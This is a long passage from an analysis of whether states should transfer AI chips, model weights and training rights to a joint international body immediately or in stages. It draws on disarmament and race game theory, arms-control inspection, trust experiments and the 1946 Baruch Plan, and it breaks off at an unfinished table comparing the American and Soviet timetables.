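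Deng and Conitzer also have a remedy for the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Each player lowers the maximum probability with which it may defect, instead of giving up defection completely. They suggest that this probability could also represent the share of resources a player devotes to a course of action. Disarmament may stop at random after every step, so nobody knows which step is the last. If the chance of stopping is 10%, each player can safely cut its remaining limit by up to 63% at a time. At 50%, it can safely cut at most a third, and above two thirds, no cut is safe. More generally, the players can get as close as they like to any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee for itself alone. A follow-up, *Disarmament Games With Resource*, reaches a similar result for players who give up fractions of a resource, which is closer to handing over chips.

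When the players can only give up whole options, there is no such guarantee. Deng and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a safe order exists is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) finds a similar difficulty in the search for disarmament that is sure to leave neither side worse off. For AI, nobody knows the payoffs, and this is probably a bigger obstacle than the computation, because a treaty would cover few enough kinds of asset for a computer to check every order.

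Indivisible assets can also be paired. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling imagines two projects that each cost 3 and are worth 2 to A and 4 to B. Each project must be carried out by a single party, and neither party can pay the other. If they negotiate the projects separately, A has no reason to do either, and B has to do both. If B can credibly refuse to do anything unless A does one, A agrees, because it then gets 4 from the two projects at a cost of 3. Pairing one member's weights with another's chips in the same step could therefore make a deal possible and keep the balance of power steady.

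### Inspections that help an attacker

Each of these schemes requires the players to know whether the others have kept their promises. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states rarely limit their arms because the inspections that would prove compliance may also reveal too much. Inspectors who check a base for banned weapons, for example, may also learn how to attack it. Fear of secret cheating is not enough to explain the rarity, they point out, because a state can usually prove that it isn't arming by letting its rival look around. A deal must make cheating visible enough to deter it without giving the inspecting side so much of an advantage that it breaks the deal to exploit what it has learned, and sometimes no level of inspection does both.

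Coe and Vaynman model one state that may arm in secret and another that may respond with an attack or an arms race. They show in an appendix that the main results also hold when both can arm. A deal without inspections survives if what a state expects to gain by cheating is no more than the reward it would lose if caught, multiplied by the chance of being caught. Otherwise, the arming state has to open itself to inspection, and whether a deal is possible depends on how much that exposes.

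Stages reduce the amount of inspection needed. Suppose membership brings a continuing benefit worth 2.5, which a country loses if the others catch it cheating. In a single exchange, cheating saves 2, so the chance of detection must be at least 80% to deter it. In the ten-step exchange, cheating saves only 0.2 at a time and risks both the benefit and the remaining steps, so the chance of detection needs to be only 6% at step 1 and 8% at step 10. The real advantage is smaller, because a tenth of a country's chips is easier to hide than all of them.

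Whether light inspections are safe depends on how much a single visit reveals. A rough count of chips may reveal little. But an inspector who learns the layout of a data centre in the first year still knows it in the third, and one who copies the model weights needs only one visit. In those cases, most of the exposure comes early even if the transfer is staged, while the inspected state still depends on what the inspectors have seen. After an immediate transfer, the declared sites would belong to the joint body, so their secrets would matter less to the state that gave them up. Inspectors would still have to look for hidden reserves, possibly at military sites, and that search would be equally sensitive under either timetable.

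Past arms agreements suggest starting with what rivals can count from outside. Coe and Vaynman find that the most successful limits between the world wars covered large warships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor without entering the other's territory. The superpowers accepted inspections only in the rare cases where inspectors would see little else.

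Iraq after the Gulf War is a warning for any plan that ties each step to a successful inspection. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Other governments could not tell which reason was the real one, and their doubts contributed to the war of 2003. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that has not cheated never appears to have cheated, so this kind of mistake cannot occur. In a staged transfer, a member that shut out inspectors because it feared attack would appear to be cheating, and the others might stop handing over their own capabilities.

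## Race models and the pace of AI: what happens during the transition period

During a transfer, members still hold some of their capabilities and can keep building more. Models of technology races help predict how hard members would compete. None of the models below includes a joint body that takes over its members' capabilities in stages, so applying them to a transfer requires some inference.

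### Safety against speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team starts with a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety is s, its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is called enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

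Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all teams choose the same safety level s. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s·e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en); if that figure exceeds 1, teams choose complete safety. Safety falls as the number of teams n or their enmity e increases. It rises with μ, the importance of capability relative to safety in deciding the winner, because lowering safety gains little when capability mostly decides the race.

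When every team knows every capability, the outcome depends on the leader's advantage over the second team, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team would have to lower its own safety to s − Δ. Winning would then be worth s − Δ to it, and losing would be worth (1−e)s. It has no reason to overtake if s is at most Δ/e, so the leader can set its safety as high as Δ/e without being overtaken.

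The table shows the chance of disaster under the model's formulas when e is 1 and μ is 2. At that value of μ, the largest possible gap in capability matters twice as much as abandoning every precaution.

| Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 6 | 67% | 71% | 72% |

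Halving the enmity among five fully informed teams would cut the risk from 67% to 45%. Making defeat more tolerable, perhaps by guaranteeing every member access to the winner's system, could therefore help almost as much as merging the five teams into two.

Adding teams can lower the risk. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

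Nobody knows the real values of μ and e, so these percentages are not forecasts. Companies are familiar with the trade-off, though. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a developer that delays a release for more testing and risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

### The joint body as a racer

A joint body that absorbs teams reduces the number of racers. Armstrong and colleagues consider mergers the most helpful way to do this, and they also expect joint projects to reduce enmity. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a supporting result from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that a more fragmented industry shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

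But a joint body that builds its own systems while its members keep theirs adds a racer. If the United States and China were the only two racers and knew each other's capabilities, adding a third would raise the risk in the table from 42% to 53%. Adding a sixth racer to five would raise it only from 67% to 72%. The real increase might be smaller, because losing to a body they partly own would probably bother members less than losing to a rival.

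More racers also mean more places where an accident could start. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends the model to two states and lets the loser's tests cause a disaster too. Each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions, so it takes fewer. When both states' precautions count equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its capability, safety can fall to 55% of its level when only the winner's precautions count. A joint body that ran its own experiments alongside its members could have a similar effect. It could avoid this by storing what it receives and training nothing until its members have stopped, but outsiders would catch up in the meantime.

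The order in which members join also matters. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5, e is 1, and everyone knows this. The leader's advantage is 0.1, so its safety is only 0.1. If the joint body absorbs the top two teams and is only as capable as the better one, its advantage over the third team is 0.5 and its safety rises to the same level. If it instead absorbs the second and third teams, and together they reach 1.0, nobody has an advantage and safety falls to zero. Teams that are behind have the most to gain from joining, so a plan that admits the most willing members first could intensify the race.

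### What members learn about one another

If members begin by disclosing their capabilities, they can raise or lower the risk of disaster. Suppose that e is 1, μ is 2, and two teams have capabilities of 1.8 and 1.7. If each team knows only its own capability, the leader chooses a safety of 0.9, because a team that capable will probably win, and the risk is 10%. Once they compare capabilities, the leader sees that its rival is close behind and chooses a safety of only 0.1, which raises the risk to 90%. If their capabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 instead, disclosure lowers the risk from 55% to 20%.

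These examples assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck, so a higher score only improves a state's chances, by an amount that depends on the race's decisiveness. If one state's score is 0.1 higher, its chance of winning is 55% when decisiveness is 2 and 88% when decisiveness is 20. In an indecisive race, two close rivals gain little by cutting corners, even if they know how close they are. States are therefore safer knowing each other's capabilities than knowing only their own, except in highly decisive races. In one simulation of two hostile states, knowing each other's capabilities becomes more dangerous than knowing only their own when decisiveness rises above about 6, the level at which a 0.1 lead gives a 65% chance of winning.

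Two Cold War cases illustrate both effects, though they do not test the model. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly to catch up. By 1961, when the United States learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Reliable disclosure might have prevented that race. But the public launch of Sputnik, also in 1957, showed that the two countries were close in space technology, and the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months.

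A race can become more decisive as it goes on. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 that a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists still published important results on fission. By 1942 the United States could predict accurately how long a bomb would take, and it greatly increased spending on the project. Something similar might happen during a long AI transition. Members might safely open their laboratories while nobody knows which research will succeed, but near the end the same openness could drive them to race.

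### Members that fall behind

A handover could also make a harmless laggard dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) models two states whose knowledge grows over time. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful system it knows how to build, deploy a weaker one that it understands better, or wait. The state that is behind waits if enmity is moderate or if it has little chance of winning. It takes the risk if enmity is high and its existing technology gives it a reasonable chance. Catching up can then make it more cautious, because it can get the same performance more safely. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human participants who were behind were also more inclined to choose the unsafe option.

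A staged transfer in which the joint body gives every member some older weights or research findings might take a member from having no chance in the race to being nearly competitive. In the model, that is the most dangerous position when enmity is high. Bringing the member level in one step would avoid this problem, but the sudden shift in power could lead the most capable member to refuse the transfer, for the reasons that bargaining theory gives.

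Sharing safety research early can also backfire. In one of the simulations by Stafford and colleagues, enmity is fairly low and two states have different levels of knowledge. If deploying the most powerful available system carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster, both states can hold back, but below about 17% both always deploy it. Lowering that risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely over the whole race. Lowering the risk further would help, and so would reducing enmity, which never increases risk in this model.

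A laggard may instead agree to stop racing. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), also a preliminary draft, examines a bargain in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard gives up the most dangerous research. The paper compares this to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear energy. The bargain can be self-enforcing because the laggard could start racing again if the sharing stopped. Regular cash payments would not work as well, because the leader would have no reason to continue them once it was too far ahead to catch. When the rewards of winning are high, the bargain works only if the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small.

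This is an argument for letting weaker members keep some chips at first, so that they can still threaten to race. An immediate transfer would remove that threat, so members would have to rely on the joint body's rules to keep the sharing going.

### The rush before the handover date

A handover date gives members a reason to build faster before it arrives, especially if their votes depend on what they hand over. Suppose member A has 60 units of capability, member B has 40, and votes are allocated in proportion to capability. If only B adds ten units before the date, its share of the votes rises from 40% to 45%. If A also adds ten, B's share rises only to 42%, so both members have rushed with little effect on the vote.

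The economist Gordon Tullock's standard contest model suggests how much members might spend. Let V be the value of all the votes, and suppose two members start level and receive votes in proportion to their spending. A member that spends x while the other spends y makes a net gain of Vx/(x+y) − x. This is greatest when Vy/(x+y)² = 1, so if both spend the same amount, each spends V/4. Together they spend half the value of the votes and end up with the equal shares they could have had without spending anything. With n members, the total spent is V(n−1)/n, or 90% of the value for ten members. The wasted money might matter less than the safety tests that developers skipped to meet the date.

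In this model, handing out the votes in stages would not reduce members' total spending. If the joint body awarded a quarter of the votes on each of four dates, members would spend a quarter as much before each date as they would if it awarded them all at once. The body could look for reckless behaviour between rounds and punish it, but members would have a reason to rush throughout the transition.

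An immediate transfer would not avoid the rush either, because negotiations would give developers plenty of warning. Even if votes didn't depend on contributions, a developer about to lose its chips would want to use them as much as it could first. It might finish a large training run a week before the handover and keep a secret copy of the weights.

The members could agree to freeze their capabilities on the day they sign, buying no more chips and starting no large training runs until the transfer. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, show when two firms might keep to such a freeze without outside enforcement. In their model, each firm advances its technology until it stops for good, and the leading firm's progress determines the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If another month of progress would raise a firm's future profits by 3% and add a 1% risk of disaster,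 the firm continues. Once the risk exceeds the gain, each firm would rather stop if the other does too.

If each firm sees immediately what the other does, both will have stopped by that point, because each knows that the other will see it stop and follow. If detection is very slow, the two may race until disaster strikes, and this is the model's only outcome if each also strongly suspects that its rival will never stop. At intermediate levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can make things worse by tempting each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

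A freeze at signature would therefore need good inspection from the first day, much as an immediate transfer would. Developers could also rush before the signing instead of before the handover, and better algorithms would still raise capability during the freeze.

Another way to prevent the rush is to base votes on what each member held at some earlier date, such as a year before talks began, so that nothing built afterwards would earn extra votes. Sales records might give a fair estimate of past chip holdings, but inspectors cannot test an unreleased model that a company has since deleted. Members that have grown quickly would object to an early date, and states that expected negotiations might rush to increase their holdings before anyone chose one.

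A fixed baseline also gives members less reason to declare everything they own, because they no longer lose votes by hiding chips. The joint body could deduct votes from any member that handed over less than its baseline, but a member whose stock had doubled since the baseline was set could still hand over the baseline amount and hide the rest.

### How much could change in two years or five

The European coal and steel pool of the 1950s had a five-year transition, but five years could be very long in AI. If the length of task AI systems can complete, measured by how long it would take a person, doubled every four months, it would grow 64-fold in two years and about 33,000-fold in five. A limit of 16 hours today would rise to about half a working year after two years and about 260 working years after five.

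The last figure only shows how quickly doublings compound. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks, so even the starting point is at the limit of what METR can measure. A small change in the doubling time also makes a large difference. If it were six months, task length would grow 16-fold in two years and about 1,000-fold in five.

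Completing longer tasks doesn't translate directly into economic or military power either. Rendall and colleagues mention sceptics who point out that brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production. But they also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. A slow transfer could still be going on when that happened.

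At this pace of growth, the end of a staged transfer would matter much more than the beginning. With task length as a rough measure of capability, a four-month doubling time means capability grows eightfold each year. If a member gave up a fifth of its capability each year for five years, while what it kept grew at that rate, it would still have 0.2 × 8⁴, or about 820 times its original capability, with one step to go. The last steps are already the hardest to enforce, and they would involve far more capability than the member had when it signed.

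Larger early steps would not help much if capability kept growing. A member that gave up nine tenths of its capability in the first year and nothing in the next three would have about 410 times its original capability by the end of the fourth. In practice, a member that had given up most of its chips could not keep increasing its capability so fast. A staged plan should therefore begin by transferring chips or the right to train, so that what members keep does not grow much before the later steps.

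### How soon outsiders catch up

If the members stop advancing but other developers do not, the outsiders will catch up. Scher and colleagues estimated that the United States leads China by six months. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, a six-month lead means the leader can complete tasks about 2.8 times as long. An outsider that far behind would catch up after six months if it kept its pace while the members froze. After two years, it would be 18 months ahead and able to complete tasks about 23 times as long as the members could. This is close to a worst case, because a follower would probably slow down once it had no leader to imitate.

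If a joint body expects outsiders to catch up before the transition ends, it can bring them in early or keep building with the chips it has received. Bringing them in early means negotiating with more parties while the first members are still handing over their capabilities. If the body keeps building while its members do too, it adds another developer to the race, which makes disaster more likely in the models. A short transition would limit both problems, as would requiring members to stop their own large training runs before the body begins its own.

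### Conditions that favour speed or stages

A fast transfer looks better if AI is advancing quickly, if small advantages may decide the race, or if outsiders are close behind. A slower one looks better if members do not trust each other and cannot yet tell quickly whether a rival has stopped, because even a well-designed freeze may then fail. Members also have more time to transfer capabilities in stages while research is so uncertain that cutting corners gains a developer little.

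Rapid progress and low trust could easily occur together, which would make both an immediate and a staged transfer risky. A reasonable compromise would be to spend a few months installing monitoring at known data centres, then transfer the leading developers' chips and right to train models in one step. Members could settle other matters, such as the exchange of research findings, more slowly. This plan would fail if the monitoring took years to build, or if the leaders used those months to rush development.

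## Experiments and simulation games on starting small

Game theory can show when rational players should build up cooperation in small steps. Real people may lose trust sooner or keep it longer than the theory predicts, and economists have tested this in the laboratory. Most of their subjects were students playing for small sums, so the experiments are better evidence of how people judge one another than of what governments would do with advanced AI.

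### Raising the stakes slowly

*One Step at a Time* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) reports the experiment closest to a choice between immediate and staged transfer. It put 256 people in Beijing, mostly students, into groups of four. In each period, every player received 20 points and chose whether to contribute a fixed stake to a common pool. If all four contributed, each got back double the stake. If anyone did not, those who had contributed lost their stake. Players could not talk to each other and did not know the number of periods or the size of later stakes.

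The groups differed only in how the stake changed over the first six periods. (The highest stake was 14 in most sessions and 12 in two of them.)

| Path of the stake | Periods 1–6 | Periods 7–12 | Groups in which all four paid, period 7 | Same, period 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High from the start | 14 | 14 | 3 of 18 | 3 of 18 |
| Low, then a jump | 2 | 14 | 6 of 18 | 6 of 18 |
| Slow rise | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 | 14 | 12 of 18 | 11 of 18 |

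The slow rise clearly did better than starting high. Its advantage over the sudden jump is less certain (p = 0.06).

Most of the difference between starting high and starting low arose in the first period. About 60% of players paid when the stake was 14, and more than 90% when it was 2. If four players decide independently, the chance that all four pay is 13% when each has a 60% chance of paying, and 66% when each has a 90% chance. Groups that failed once rarely recovered. In every period, fewer than a fifth of the groups that had failed in the previous period succeeded.

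An easy first step therefore helps when a joint body needs every member to take part, though nearly a third of the groups that started low still failed. Later steps also have to stay small, because the jump from 2 to 14 broke up about half of the groups that had been cooperating. If AI capability grew eightfold a year, annual steps that looked equal in a treaty might seem to members more like this sevenfold jump than a slow rise.

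Players in the experiment had no incentive to cheat. At a stake of 14, each player ended the period with 34 points if everyone contributed, while a player who held back ended with only 20. The game therefore models states that want a joint body and fear only that others will stay out, rather than a state that hopes to get ahead while the others disarm. Players also lost little when cooperation failed, since a stake of 14 points was worth about five US cents and everyone received 20 new points in the next period.

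Trust built in one group did not last long in another. After period 12, Ye and colleagues shuffled the players into new groups and kept the stake high. In the first period after the shuffle, 86% of the players whose stakes had risen slowly before paid, compared with 74% of the others, but the difference disappeared after that period. A change of government halfway through a transfer might similarly undo earlier progress.

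A minor weakness of the study is that Asher, Nikolov and Ye (2015) entered the experiment in a public registry five years after the main sessions, so the entry cannot show which predictions they made in advance.

### When one side gains by cheating

Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021) added the missing temptation to betray trust in *Building trust*. They paired 684 students as senders and receivers. If the sender offered no trust, the sender earned 24 points and the receiver 15. Full trust earned them 56 and 42 if the receiver honoured it, but 0 and 80 if the receiver betrayed it. In the gradual version, senders could also offer low or medium trust, which put less at risk and brought smaller gains. In the all-or-nothing version, they could offer only full trust or none. After each round there was a 75% chance of another, so a pair played four rounds on average and never knew which would be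 the last.

One receiver in eight was a computer that always honoured trust, and the rest were people who could choose whether to honour it. A sender who refused trust for all four rounds earned 4 × 24 = 96 points. A sender who trusted fully earned 4 × 56 = 224 points with a trustworthy receiver. With a receiver who cheated, that sender earned nothing in the first round and an average of 24 points in each of the other three, or 72 in total. Full trust was therefore the better choice if more than (96 − 72)/(224 − 72), or about 16%, of receivers were trustworthy.

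Kartal and colleagues repeated the comparison with riskier terms. In the table, a joint gain of 0 means a pair did no better than if the sender had never offered trust, and 1 means it did as well as it would have with full trust offered and honoured in every round.

| Version | Share of trustworthy receivers needed for full trust to pay | Joint gain, gradual | Joint gain, all-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
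| Baseline | 16% | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Betrayal of full trust costs the sender 20 points | 26% | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Honoured full trust brings the sender only 36 points | 33% | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Same, and three receivers in eight are computers that always cheat | 33% | 0.13 | 0.01 |

Only the differences in the first and last rows are statistically significant. In the baseline, enough receivers honoured full trust that testing them with smaller amounts mostly wasted time. With the cheating computers, about 60% of senders in the all-or-nothing version offered no trust in the first two rounds, compared with about 20% in the gradual version.

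Receivers also tended to honour full trust more often in the all-or-nothing version than in the gradual one. Kartal and colleagues suggest that frequent testing may signal distrust or make receivers think harder about what they could gain by cheating. Many receivers said afterwards that they had honoured low trust in the hope of being offered more, so good behaviour at low stakes was weak evidence of what they would do later, much as Hua and Watson's model predicts.

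Allies that already trust one another might therefore lose by moving slowly, while rivals with good reason to expect cheating might cooperate only if they can start small. The experiment probably understates the value of caution between rivals, because a betrayed sender could still earn 24 points in every later round. A state that had given its chips to a rival that kept its own might have no comparable fallback.

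### Several small contributions instead of one

Kartal and colleagues let their games continue for an unknown number of rounds because, in theory, trust is hard to build gradually when players know when the game will end. In an experiment they cite, employers and workers knew how long they could deal with each other, and the successful pairs had high wages and high effort from the start.

In *Giving Little by Little* by Duffy, Ochs and Vesterlund (2007), however, players contributed even though they knew when the game would end. The 240 subjects played in groups of three, and each player started every game with six chips worth 10 cents each. A chip placed in a shared account paid 5 cents to each of the three players, so it cost its giver 5 cents and gained the group 5 cents overall. In some sessions, everyone also received a 10-cent bonus if the account reached 12 chips, after which further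 chips added nothing. Some groups could contribute only once, while others could contribute in four rounds and saw the total after each.

| | Average chips given, one round | Average chips given, four rounds | Games reaching 12 chips, one round | Games reaching 12 chips, four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 2.65 | 5.16 | 1 of 300 | 18 of 300 |
| Bonus at 12 chips | 3.02 | 6.51 | 0 of 300 | 38 of 300 |

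Without the bonus, players who cared only about money and reasoned back from the last round would have given nothing. Cooperation weakened towards the end but did not disappear. With the bonus, among players who had seen someone else in their group give in the previous round, 44% gave in round 2 and 27% in round 4. Contributions also fell as players gained experience. Without the bonus, the average contribution in the four-round game dropped from 7.2 chips in the first five games to 3.3 in the last five. Governments with experienced negotiators might behave more like the players in those later games.

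Schelling argued that small steps help because each side can test the other's good faith without risking much. Duffy and colleagues checked this with a four-round game in which players could not see what the others had given. Players contributed about as much as they did when they could see. Perhaps people give more when they are asked four times. If so, the extra contributions are not evidence for a treaty in which each step depends on the other side having taken the last one.

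*Incremental Approaches to Establishing Trust* (Kurzban, Rigdon and colleagues, 2008) compared small, rising investments in a partner with a single investment and with other patterns, and it also reported mixed results.

### Adding members one at a time

A joint body could also start with few members and admit others later. Weber tested this in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (2006) with a game in which each player chose an effort from 1 to 7. Each player's pay depended on their own choice and on the lowest choice in the group. Each player earned 90 cents if everyone chose 7 and 30 cents if everyone chose 1. A player who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 lost 30 cents.

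Five groups started with 12 players, and in all five the lowest choice eventually fell to 1. Another nine groups started with two players and grew to 12, nearly always by one player at a time, and newcomers had seen the lowest choice in every earlier period. When these groups first reached 12 players, the lowest choice was 7 in three of them, between 3 and 5 in another three, and 1 in the rest. So slow growth sometimes worked, unlike starting large, but the evidence from so few groups is weak. The difference between the two sets of groups is only marginally significant if each group counts as one observation.

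Growth failed completely in three groups whose newcomers did not know what had happened before they joined. By the time each group had eight members, its lowest choice had fallen to 1. A joint body that admitted states gradually might therefore need to show candidates its record of inspections and completed handovers, even if its founders would rather keep it secret.

In a related experiment, Weber let four players act as managers and decide how fast their groups should grow. All four expanded too quickly at first, and cooperation fell. Two of them started again more slowly and reached 12 members with lowest choices of 6 and 7. Weber suggests that expanding a group once it meets certain conditions may work better than following a fixed schedule. This favours admitting new members only when existing members are shown to be cooperating, although two successful groups are weak evidence.

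Small setbacks can also recur because people come to expect them. In one of Weber's groups, players seemed to learn that the lowest choice fell by 1 whenever someone joined, and several then lowered their own choices in anticipation. Members of a joint body might similarly come to expect slightly less compliance after every expansion.

A group can grow even when its members are free to leave. In *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation* (2017), Yang, Xu and colleagues let groups merge voluntarily and let members leave. Larger groups could earn more, and large groups that cooperated well emerged in most of the communities they studied. Some players who doubted the arrangement at first later adopted its norms. But unlike these players, a state that broke out of a joint body might use what it had learned there to build a dangerous technology.

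People waiting to join Weber's groups also did nothing in the meantime, but states and companies outside a joint body could keep improving their own AI.

### Concessions without an agreement

All of these experiments started from rules that someone else had set. The psychologist Charles Osgood wanted to know how two hostile states could begin reducing tension without any agreement. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), he proposed that one side announce a series of small concessions, carry them out on schedule and invite the other to respond. It would make larger concessions if the other side reciprocated, but keep enough weapons to retaliate if it took advantage. He called this graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT.

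A state could apply this to AI by opening one data centre to foreign inspectors before asking its rival to do the same. It would keep control of its other chips until it saw how the rival responded. Unlike in a staged treaty, the state would make its first concessions without relying on a promise from the rival to match them.

Svenn Lindskold reviewed the experimental evidence in 1978 and found considerable support for the separate parts of the proposal. In laboratory games, players cooperated more when the other side announced its cooperative intentions, and repeated conciliatory acts increased trust. Equal strength between the two sides helped protect the conciliatory one from exploitation. This last result matters most for a transfer, because a concession that upset the balance of power would remove that protection. However, players in these games could usually see at once whether the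 other side had cooperated, while a state watching for hidden chips or copied weights could not.

### Simulation games about an AI race

Role-playing games can include some of what laboratory games leave out, especially capabilities that grow between turns. In *Intelligence Rising*, participants play governments and AI companies, deciding what to develop and how to deal with their rivals. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what facilitators saw in 43 of these games over four years. International agreements came up repeatedly, as did doubts about whether they would hold. Weak cybersecurity and unexpected crises could also change the course of a game.

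A theft of model weights during a staged transfer could give one member capabilities that the timetable didn't provide for. An immediate transfer would leave less time for theft before the handover, but it would also put more material worth stealing in one place.

These games are more realistic than the laboratory games in some ways, but they are weaker evidence of cause and effect because the facilitators reported patterns across many games without running a controlled comparison. If an agreement made late in a game collapses, it may have come too late, or the players may have turned to it only because the race was already out of control. The same game could test the two speeds directly. Half of the groups, chosen at random, would hand all their chips to a joint body in one turn, and the other half would do so over five turns while the capabilities they kept continued to grow.

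## Atomic energy, 1946 to 1949: the dispute over the order of steps

In 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs and to put the plants that made them under an international authority. No other country had the bomb, but the Soviet Union was trying to build one. The two governments had agreed that any transfer should happen in stages, but they could not agree on who should give up what first, and they never began the first stage.

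The American, British and Soviet foreign ministers agreed on stages in December 1945, when they met in Moscow and proposed a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. The Commission was to work in separate stages, each of which would build confidence before the next began. Wu (1972) reports in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, that the Soviet side accepted this mainly in return for tying the Commission closely to the UN Security Council, where it had a veto.

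### What the authority would have owned

Early in 1946 the State Department asked five consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, to design a system of control. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The authority would control the world's uranium and thorium and own every plant that could make material for bombs. It would also do research, including on weapons. Countries could still run power stations and research reactors under licence. The document became known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, after Dean Acheson, whose committee oversaw the work, and David Lilienthal, who led the consultants.

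The consultants did not believe inspection alone would be enough. The same equipment could produce fuel for power stations or for bombs, so if countries kept their own plants, inspectors would have to work out which they were making. Secrecy around each national programme would also keep rival countries afraid. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations, later gave another reason for international ownership. If only the Authority could lawfully run dangerous plants, any such plant in other hands would be a clear sign of cheating.

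The consultants also planned for the Authority's collapse. The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among several countries so that no one country would be left with all of them. The consultants estimated that a government seizing a plant would need about a year to make enough bombs to be a serious threat, which would give the others time to respond.

The plan had a technical weakness. The consultants wanted the Authority to supply countries with "denatured" fuel, which it would treat to make it unsuitable for bombs. Other scientists soon objected that this was impractical, and Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, note that the objection proved correct.

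### How knowledge and plants would have changed hands

The consultants wrote little about stages in their first draft. They expected the timetable to emerge in negotiations, and they feared that writing one in advance would signal distrust of the Soviet Union. Acheson's committee insisted on including one. One member, the science administrator Vannevar Bush, pointed out that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home and now relied on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept a large army. Giving up the bomb in one step would therefore leave the Soviet Union stronger overall. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wanted to know what position Americans would be in if someone double-crossed them halfway through.

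The consultants gave way and described a transition in three broad phases. During the negotiations, the United States would explain enough theory for other governments to understand the proposal. Once the Authority existed, it would survey the world's uranium and take control of it, set up laboratories and start recording production at the American plants. Later it would take over the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, and the stocks of bomb fuel. The consultants did not say whether the Authority would keep the existing bombs or destroy them.

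Members would share their knowledge in the same order. When the Authority was ready to take over an activity, they would have to tell it everything they knew about that activity, so the United States could keep its weapons designs secret until a late stage. The consultants accepted that even the first disclosures were risky. They thought these might save a rival bomb programme a year or so, or perhaps no time at all.

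Only the survey and control of uranium had a fixed place in this sequence, because every other step depended on it. The consultants left the order of the other steps to negotiation because they thought it would affect whether countries accepted the plan but not whether the plan could work. They assured American readers that if the plan collapsed during the transition, the United States would still have the plants on its own territory and would be in a favourable position. This also meant that the Soviet Union would be at a disadvantage until the transition was nearly over.

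### Two timetables

Baruch presented the official American plan on 14 June 1946. He kept the Authority but left more of the mining and refining to private companies. He also added penalties for violators. In his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he said that punishment should be immediate and certain, and that no country should be able to use its Security Council veto to escape it. He argued that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, leaving little time for debate.

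Baruch also made clear that the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its full knowledge only after the system of control was working and the punishments were in place. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the United States offered to eliminate its whole stockpile once the Authority could ensure that no other state was able to build a bomb. President Truman privately took the same view, writing to Baruch that July that they should not "throw away our gun" until they were sure that the rest of the world could not arm.

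Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order five days after Baruch's speech: a ban first, then a detailed system of control. All countries would agree never to make or use atomic weapons, and would destroy any they had within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain.

| Step | American order | Who is exposed | Soviet order | Who is exposed |
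|---|---|---|---|---|
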